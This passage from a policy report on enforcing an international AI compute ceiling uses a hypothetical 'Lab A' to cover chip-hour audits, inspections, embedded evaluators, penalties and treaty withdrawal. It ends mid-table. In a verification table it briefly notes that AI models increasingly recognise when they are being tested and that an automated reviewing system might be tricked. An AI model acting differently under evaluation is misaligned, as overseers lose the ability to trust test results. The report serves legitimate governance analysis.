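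Suppose Ines Rocha, Lab A's head of internal audit, does this for October to December. The quarter has 92 days, so 20,000 chips provide 44.2 million chip-hours.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 26 days on all chips | 12.5 |
| Serving customers | 17.0 |
| Small experiments and tests | 4.5 |
| Repairs and recorded idle time | 2.2 |
| **Accounted for** | **36.2** |
| **Available** | **44.2** |
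| **Missing** | **8.0** |

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4×10^18 FLOP an hour, so the missing time is enough for 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the approval threshold. Somebody at Lab A could have trained a model that needed a permit, and Rocha has to find out what the chips were doing.

The method depends on an accurate count of the chips and accurate labels for the work they do. Inspectors can count chips by walking through the building, and Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to confirm that none leave. Labels are harder to check, because the chip-hours still add up if a lab records a training job as serving customers. Inspectors can compare the labels with invoices. If customers paid for only enough answers to fill 11 million chip-hours, Lab A has to explain the other 6 million that it recorded as serving customers.

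An inspector can also rerun parts of declared jobs and compare the results. If Lab A had falsified a tenth of its entries and she reran 30 chosen at random, she would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of missing every false one. But she needs chips that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to arrange between rival countries. Rerunning an honestly reported job can also give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

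Even careful accounts will have an error of perhaps 1 percent. For Lab A's quarter, that is about 440,000 chip-hours, enough for 6×10^23 FLOP. This error matters little under the invented clause, whose approval threshold is 16 times higher, unless a model is already close to its ceiling. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires approval above 10^22 FLOP, the error could hide about 60 unapproved runs. Chip-hour accounts are therefore much better at enforcing a slowdown than a near-total halt.

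### Which checks are ready

Scher's catalogue contains 28 ways for governments to verify restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group, he informally ranks the options by their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28 are most relevant to Lab A.

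| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on request | The company keeps an auditable record and gives inspectors the parts they ask for | Weaker evidence than an auditor on site can provide | Easier to introduce than resident auditors, with a precedent in chemical weapons inspections |
| Resident auditors | The authorities keep full-time auditors inside the company | More intrusive than a request for files | A long precedent in nuclear power |
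| Automated code review | An AI system reads code, experiment logs and documents and reports possible violations | Someone might trick the reviewing system, or keep code from it | Similar tools look for bugs, but need adapting and testing |
| Model evaluations | Outsiders test models for gains in ability that the declared work does not explain | Models increasingly recognise tests | Possible now, but only as a reason to investigate further |
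| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through protected channels | Someone has to know, and be willing to speak | Straightforward to introduce |

For declared companies, Scher ranks automated code review first, resident auditors second, records provided on request tenth of twelve, and model evaluations eleventh. His ranking suits a treaty that restricts research, where a violation may be an idea expressed in a few lines of code. Records deserve a higher rank under a compute ceiling, because a violation then consists of using too much compute, and the logs show how much was used.

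He judges that governments could easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed attestations from employees. Checking what chips are doing needs the most research. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes are ready to use, although how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

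Money may weaken that loyalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Staff at AI companies may hold shares worth millions, so a token reward would not cover what they could lose. Under the SEC's terms, a case that brought in $200 million would earn its whistleblower $20 million to $60 million. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which matters most where the employer and the government are on the same side.

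Existing law protects only some whistleblowers. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer in Whitlock's department who reported an unlicensed training run might meet neither condition, so the law implementing the agreement would need its own whistleblower protection.

### Human inspectors or technical proof

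*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments need no new technology for a slowdown. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies in each other's countries. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use, which is roughly what a company's head of information security can see. They could also question staff, examine the hardware, and use AI agents to search the archives. The essay says most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, so giving inspectors this access would mostly mean granting permissions.

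The model for such inspections is nuclear arms control. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades after the Cold War. The comparison is useful, but it makes AI inspection look easier than it is. Inspectors can see a warhead without relying on its owner's records, whereas at an AI company they mostly see records, written by the company's own software, of events they can't observe directly.

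The other side wants to remove that dependence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for developers to be able to prove claims about their systems, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, so that nobody has to trust "assertions and documentation".

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check such claims:

- Security features inside the chips record traces of their activity. This could give the clearest view, but the inspecting country has to trust whoever made the chips.
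- Taps on the network intercept the data that chips exchange, and a trusted computer compares them with the work the company declared.
- Sensors measure something physical, such as electric power, and analysts check whether the declared work would account for it.

They add three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each of the six methods could in principle catch a violation on its own, so a cheat would have to evade them all. They still expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

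According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, someone who wants to hide training on chips that supposedly serve customers needs spare computing power, somewhere to store the results, and a way to pass them between chips. By the article's standard, a check is trustworthy only if it does at least one of the following: accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory, wipes the memory every few minutes, or reduces the room for hidden messages in the output to below 0.01 percent. Its author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels.

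The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. One of their proposals is a compromise between the two sides. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while answers to customers are only text. Inspectors could therefore let chips connect quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly to everything else, and then check the cables. Lab A could accept this for chips that only serve customers, but not for chips it uses for training.

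For a national authority dealing with Lab A, inspectors and records are probably enough to start with. To hide a large run, Lab A would have to falsify its logs, chip inventory, power data and invoices consistently while dozens of employees kept quiet. A foreign government could hide one more easily, because it could order the company, the electricity supplier and the employees to tell the same story. Instruments that the host government did not build would help most in that case, but there is little reason to delay inspections until they exist, since inspectors on site could make cheating harder in the meantime.

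### Secrets, privacy and hidden chips

Companies will first object that foreign inspectors are spies. The AI Frontiers essay replies that inspection would reveal little more to states, because they can already steal AI secrets easily. Employees move between companies and publish their research, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. This may be true of research ideas that hundreds of people know, but it is a weak argument for giving a rival lawful access to everything. An inspector with a search tool could read a year of messages in an afternoon, without needing to know where to look or risking arrest as a spy does.

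Inspectors should see only what they need to enforce the rule. For a FLOP ceiling, they need job logs, chip counts, power data and a way to check samples of the work, but not the model's parameters or the reasons for a new training method. A ban on "significant" improvements in training would require much wider access, because an inspector would have to understand a method to decide whether it was allowed. Precise rules therefore protect trade secrets and make breaches easier to identify.

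Employees also have reasons to object, because reading staff messages and recording keystrokes could expose union organising, illness or criticism of a government. Scher warns that bad actors could use verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated screening that passes a case to a person only when necessary. Baker and colleagues would restrict verification to computing on thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. For Lab A, the authority could read job logs routinely but would need a warrant to read private messages.

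These measures do not cover data centres that inspectors do not know about. Scher considers this the hardest problem, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves and a secret project needs only chips. The AI Frontiers essay is more hopeful because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare those makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and check further with satellite images and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since distributed training lets many small sites train a model together.

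Small errors in such a count can matter. If a country had five million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 50,000 could reach the first year's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Some of the missing chips would be broken or misrecorded, so the discrepancy would not prove a violation, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask for access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. Governments may be just as reluctant to demand an inspection of a suspected data centre.

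### What became of the embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are the closest thing so far to whole-lab inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but letting outsiders stay was new. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

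| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with company computers, offices and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can redact defined categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions |
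| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing tests of model behaviour | Plans to inform both OpenAI and the public |
| METR | OpenAI | Assessment of misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and another of monitoring | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who analyse models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some made public |

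Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the contract talks. Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any of these evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Anthropic's staff may speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted.

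OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the group's work as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

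In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also approves the members of some teams. An authority enforcing a ceiling could not accept that arrangement, because Lab A would be choosing both its inspectors and the people they interview.

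Evaluators can also have commercial ties to the companies they examine. METR does not take payment, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems a sensible minimum, since an evaluator's finding could halt a $100 million training run.

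A separate METR project, which began before the September pledge, provides the best evidence of what outsiders can learn. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report alone could not have known.

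Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder but said the details would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would not help a slowdown. A national authority could check the evidence without exposing it to competitors by reading it in confidence and publishing only its decision.

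Inspectors may also have too much material to read. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and handed much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in a passage quoted by Mother Jones that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident. Whole-lab inspection could have the same problem because it relies on agents to search company archives. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory at all. His firm sells security services, but six people are clearly too few to read a whole company's output.

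In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, she writes, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A compute ceiling avoids much of this difficulty, because an auditor can test the claim that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP. But Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive, and its ban on sharing architecture details might cover the number of parameters, which the auditor needs for the simplest estimate. An implementing law would have to override those limits.

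### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Their access resembles what Altman and Amodei promised, but it is mandatory. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

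The inspectors work for the Commission, which assigns them to sites and moves them after a few years so that they do not become too friendly with the plant's staff. Plant owners fund the system through fees to the Commission, so no inspector depends on a contract with the company under inspection. The inspectors follow standard procedures and can call in specialists. METR's team at Anthropic has no comparable support, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

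Inspectors can miss problems even when they are permanently on site. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor over several years. Resident inspectors worked there throughout, but the hole was discovered only when workers came across it during repairs in 2002. An inspector at Lab A could likewise walk past a busy rack of chips every morning without asking whose job it was running, but the regular chip-hour accounts would give her a reason to ask.

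### Lab A's fifth control: the audit record

The fifth entry in Lab A's invented list reads:

- Lab A records all eight items for every training job, including requests that it refuses, and keeps the records for ten years.
- The log is append-only. Every midnight the scheduler sends the latest hash to the national authority, which forwards it to the other parties to the treaty.
- After each quarter Rocha compares the chip-hours available with those in the log, and checks the result against power meters and customer invoices. Lab A has ten days to explain any gap above 1 percent.
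- Two resident inspectors, whom the authority employs and replaces every three years, can enter any room and read any job log. They can examine code on site but cannot copy it, and they do not see customers' conversations.
- Any employee may speak to the inspectors in private. Lab A may not ask who did, or punish anyone for it.
- The authority publishes whether Lab A complied and lists any kind of record that it could not see. Lab A may ask it to withhold technical details, but not the conclusion.

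In January, Rocha reports the 8 million missing chip-hours to the resident inspectors. The chip inventory shows that an engineer took 5,300 chips out of the scheduler for repairs on 1 October and returned them on 2 December. The log records one day of repairs and nothing after that, but the power meters show the chips working at close to full load for the rest of the two months. When an inspector asks about them, a researcher admits that his group used the chips directly to train a model. The training took about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and the group had no permit for it.

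## Penalties, withdrawal and the incentive to cheat

The national authority now has proof that a group at Lab A trained a model without a permit. Its response will influence what Lab A and its rivals do the next time a permit would slow them down. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

### How large a fine would have to be

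Suppose Lab A, which has annual revenue of $50 billion, considers a more serious breach than the one described earlier. It could earn an extra $3 billion by training a model above the ceiling and selling it a year before its rivals have anything as good. The law allows a fine of 3 percent of revenue, or $1.5 billion, and the authority detects half of all such breaches. The expected fine is therefore $0.75 billion, so cheating leaves Lab A $2.25 billion better off on average. To deter the breach, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, or 12 percent of revenue.

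Better detection lowers that figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 percent of the faults in those eight. The chance of catching any one fault is 32 percent in a single audit, so Lab A's fine would have to exceed $9.4 billion. Over three yearly audits the chance rises to about 69 percent, and the fine would have to exceed $4.4 billion. Under a 3 percent limit, a fine of $1.5 billion is smaller than a $3 billion gain even if the authority catches every breach, so the book's conclusion that detection matters more than the size of the penalty does not help here. Three yearly audits would also come too late to stop a model that takes 117 days to train.

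The 3 percent figure comes from the EU AI Act. The table compares it with the maximum fines under some other laws that regulators can use against technology companies.

| Law | Maximum fine, as a share of yearly revenue | Fine on $50 billion | Detection needed to deter a $3 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | $1.5 billion | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | 7% | $3.5 billion | 86% |
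| China's personal data law | 5% | $2.5 billion | Impossible |
| EU competition law | 10% | $5 billion | 60% |
| EU Digital Markets Act, repeat offences | 20% | $10 billion | 30% |

Only the last exceeds 12 percent, and it applies to a few very large platforms that break the same rules twice. A law that caps penalties at a fixed sum becomes weaker as companies grow. A cap of $10 million, for instance, would be 0.02 percent of Lab A's revenue.

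Revenue is also an awkward basis for fining AI companies, because their value depends heavily on what investors think they will earn later. Three percent of Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would have been $138 million, not much more than the $112 million that Lab A's first run cost. A law could instead set the fine as a multiple of what the company gained by cheating. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the fine would have to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. But the authority would then have to prove the size of the gain, which the two sides could dispute for years.

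A smaller fine than the formula gives might be enough, because a company that breaks the law may also lose customers, staff and lawsuits, and many managers obey rules without calculating anything. But even the formula's fine might be too small if executives think that inspectors will never catch them, or that the first company to automate AI research will earn far more than $3 billion. The 12 percent is therefore a rough figure, though it suggests that current limits are too low by a large factor.

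### Penalties that remove the benefit

A fine alone lets Lab A keep the model. If the authority also bans its use, Lab A loses the $3 billion whenever it is caught, and the fine needed for deterrence falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. The ban must also cover use inside the company. Erasing every copy under supervision would be safer. There is a precedent in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021 that it had developed by misusing customers' photos.

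Suspending Lab A's permission to train would set it back against its rivals. If a year's lead is worth $3 billion, falling a year behind a rival costs roughly the same. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a suspension would have to last about two years to deter the breach on its own. Suspension is easy to apply under the invented law because the authority can stop issuing permits.

Taking away chips may cost the company less, even though it sounds harsher. Lab A could rent 20,000 replacements for about $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. To prevent this, the order would have to cover rented chips too, which would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

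Personal penalties can deter people who might not worry about a fine on their company. Lab A can pay a fine out of revenue, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time personally. A false attestation would give prosecutors clear written evidence. Fear of prison could also lead employees to hide mistakes, so the law should limit prison to people who knowingly break the rule or conceal a breach.

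Honest mistakes need milder treatment. If Lab A discovers that it undercounted a run by 2 percent and reports the error, a huge fine would mainly discourage other companies from reporting their own errors. Competition authorities address a similar problem by waiving the fine for the first cartel member to confess. An AI authority could order a correction after a first error and fine the company only if it repeats the error or conceals it.

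European officials are now in the early stages of this kind of escalating enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter, three civil society groups have urged the EU to follow up with the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute, because the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves.

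### Whether a government would punish its own champion

The Commission is questioning two American companies. A government regulating its own country's leading developer has more to lose, because a long suspension could let a foreign rival take the lead.

Both the United States and China have imposed large fines on companies that now develop AI. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the US government $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. This was about 9 percent of its revenue the previous year, yet its share price rose when the news came out. In 2021 China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019, for abusing its market power. Both companies continued to develop their main products after the fines.

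A government would therefore probably fine the company first, and perhaps penalize a few employees. It might ban the release of a single model it considered dangerous, as the American export directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests. It seems much less likely to suspend all large training runs unless it is confident that its rivals are obeying the same limits. It seems least likely to confiscate the company's chips.

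The other parties to the treaty may find this choice unsatisfactory, because if Lab A pays $6 billion to its own treasury and keeps the model, its government is richer and its country is further ahead. The parties should therefore agree beforehand that a model trained in breach of the treaty may not be used anywhere. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when audits find unacceptable risks. This would take the decision away from a government that favours one company, but governments would be reluctant to give up that power.

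### When a government tolerates a breach

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets each member country set its own penalties for companies and researchers, but the penalties must be severe enough to deter violations. A member country that suspects another of ignoring a breach can complain. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, make the offending country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

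In the most important disputes, the council would judge the United States or China, its only two initial members. If finding a violation requires consensus, as ordering an inspection does, the accused country can block the finding.

As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions" against a country or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action. The draft argues that stating this openly makes deterrence clearer. But a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might well retaliate even if it had promised not to, and nobody could sensibly threaten a strike because Lab A was 10 percent over its ceiling. A slowdown agreement therefore needs milder responses to ordinary breaches.

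One of these is reciprocal suspension. Under the general law of treaties, a country can suspend a two-party treaty if the other party commits a serious breach. The response could also be proportionate. If the United States tolerated a model trained with 1.1×10^26 FLOP in the first year, China could let one of its companies train a model up to the same size. This would remove the American advantage without ending the agreement, but it would put a second model over the limit.

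*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how such responses affect agreements enforced by devices on the chips. If both sides can leave immediately, a country gains little from cheating once the other detects it and leaves too. Fixed rules built into the chips can work less well, because a country that has secretly found a way around them gets a head start while its rival is still working out how to disable the restrictions on its own chips. Making an agreement hard to leave may therefore help a country that cheats, if the honest side takes longer to get out.

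### The shrinking time to respond

The threat to resume development deters cheating only if the country making it would still have time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

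In the model, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that cheats can use the extra capacity, so after two years the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, even though neither country's AI models have improved. With less time to react, each side has to monitor more closely. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries keep doing verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the limit moves from 18.9 months to 25.5.

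Gan compares these periods with a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause for five years. The plan would need much cheaper monitoring or other help. The exact number of months deserves little weight, because Gan assumed the countries' gains and losses and took several inputs from the same group's scenario. The model also includes only the resources spent on monitoring, not the damage inspections could do by exposing secrets. But its main mechanism does not depend on the exact figures. An agreement that freezes models while data centres keep growing becomes easier to break every month, so the parties need to strengthen monitoring over time or limit the growth of computing capacity.

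The invented clause has a milder version of the problem because it lets models grow. But if Lab A's capacity quadruples in a year while its ceiling only doubles, the lab could exceed the ceiling faster at the end of the year than at the start.

### Countries outside the agreement

A common objection to any slowdown is that development will move to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, replies that a coalition does not need every country to join if it controls the supply of advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Countries outside the coalition could not replace this supply chain, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete.

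The team would combine this with rewards and penalties. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer countries would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed outside would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, wider sanctions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", which would deny the most advanced chips to countries that do not take part. The Montreal Protocol is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since its restrictions on trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members gave those countries a reason to join.

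Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree that tracking new chips is feasible because there are few suppliers, but they are more worried about chips that owners already have. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. China has about 1.1 million of the rest. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 such chips would be five times as many as Lab A uses.

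Hidden chips become more dangerous as training needs less compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a site that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach Lab A's approval threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and the first year's ceiling in less than ten months. The paper considers only technical feasibility, so the political obstacles are additional.

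The MIRI team itself lists further problems. Researchers could move abroad, member states could secretly pay for work in other countries, and firms outside the agreement could undercut those inside it and then lobby to stay out. Non-members could also develop methods that need fewer chips, although the team expects this would take a country with little compute many years.

The argument depends most on which countries stay outside the agreement. A coalition of the United States, China and their main suppliers could probably contain a small country with a few thousand chips. A coalition without China would face a rival that already has more than a million chips and is trying to build its own supply chain. Trade penalties on China might become part of the race that the agreement was supposed to slow.

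Countries without frontier companies can also use access to their customers as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI products that have passed safety tests and independent audits. If they acted together, a company that refused the tests or audits would lose a large market. But the threat would not affect models that a company kept for internal use, and each country would struggle to maintain its restrictions while its neighbours bought the better product.

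So far these governments have chosen a softer form of cooperation. In November, Canada joined a French-led declaration with Japan, Norway and several AI companies, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The participants promise to share information and set up early warning of serious incidents, but the declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa did not object to its contents but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

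### How the limits end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when a compute limit should rise or end. None of the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties it surveys sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how one country may leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would use expert judgement to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties had not accepted the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

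A fixed date for relaxing the limits is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Expert judgement could track the danger more closely, but governments may disagree with the experts or with one another about which dangers count. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the condition had been that the system withstand the first test, governments would have relaxed the limits too early.

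It seems reasonable for experts to propose the conditions and governments to decide. The weak point of Finke's plan is that the limits can lapse if governments cannot agree, so a country that wants to race can just refuse every proposal until the term runs out. A rule that kept the last limit in force would instead favor countries that wanted to keep the limits, and some countries would refuse to sign for that reason. A compromise might let the ceiling rise at a slow, fixed rate until the parties agree on something else.

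A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, after four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members would learn of a withdrawal in time to respond to the outsider. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

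Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. They want to stop a country from leaving and racing ahead, whereas Finke wants governments to feel safe enough to join. A country that believed its vital interests were at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips before leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. Each country decided for itself that events were extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal.

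Four months' notice may be workable if the limits still apply during that period. Lab A needs 117 days for a run of 8×10^25 FLOP, so other countries would have nearly eight months' warning before it finished a model of that size. A company with ten times as many chips could finish the same run 12 days after the notice expired. A country that discovers cheating should also be able to suspend its own obligations without giving notice.

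### What companies do when they expect the limits to end

Lab A has already timed one training run to benefit from a higher ceiling. A set date for ending all limits would have much larger effects.

Finke notes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare in the meantime. They could buy chips to serve customers, collect training data, and test new methods in runs too small to need a permit. Over five years, the ceiling might double annually while companies build enough capacity to increase their largest run fivefold each year. When the limits end, they could then start a run nearly 100 times as large as the ceiling would have allowed. The agreement would have delayed the danger and then concentrated it in a few months. Raising the ceiling in steps would spread out the increase, and a limit on chip purchases would reduce it.

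The gain from cheating also shrinks as the agreement nears its end. If a year's lead is worth $3 billion, and the value falls in proportion to the time left, a three-month lead is worth $0.75 billion. That equals the expected fine under the 3 percent rule, so even a weak penalty might deter a breach in the last few weeks. But this requires that inspectors stay and that the authority can still punish the company after the agreement ends. If its powers ended with the agreement, Lab A would only have to avoid detection until the final day.

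Expiry dates also attract lobbying, because companies know when governments will decide whether to extend the limits and can argue that an extension would waste the chips they have bought. Governments could weaken this argument by warning from the beginning that building capacity during the agreement gives companies no right to use it for larger training runs.

### Lab A's sixth control: the penalty

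The last entry in Lab A's invented list reads:

- If Lab A makes an honest mistake and reports it within ten days of finding it, the authority orders a correction without a fine. A repeated mistake can cost up to 1 percent of yearly worldwide revenue.
- For carelessness the maximum is 3 percent, and Lab A gets no new permits until it has repaired the fault.
- For a knowing breach by the company the maximum is 12 percent, and the authority may refuse new permits for up to two years.
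- Lab A erases every copy of a model trained in breach, under supervision, and may not use the model's output to train another.
- Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule or hides a breach faces a personal fine or prison. A manager who took reasonable steps does not.
- The government reports every breach and penalty to the other parties within 30 days. The authority can still punish a breach after the limits end.

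Because Lab A would also lose the model, a 12 percent fine would deter the $3 billion breach if the authority detected just over a third of cases.

In January the authority applies these rules to the unlicensed run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The researchers knew they needed a permit, but the inspectors find no sign that Lab A's leaders knew of the run. Lab A was careless, because 5,300 chips stayed outside the scheduler for two months and nobody asked why. The authority fines it $250 million, or 0.5 percent of revenue. The fine would have been larger if Ines Rocha had not reported the missing chip-hours. Lab A erases the model and gets no new permits until every chip that draws power also appears in the scheduler. The engineer and the head of the research group pay personal fines. Joan Whitlock, who cannot show that she ever checked on chips sent for repair, pays a smaller one.

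The completed list of controls is:

| Control | Rule at Lab A | Who acts | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
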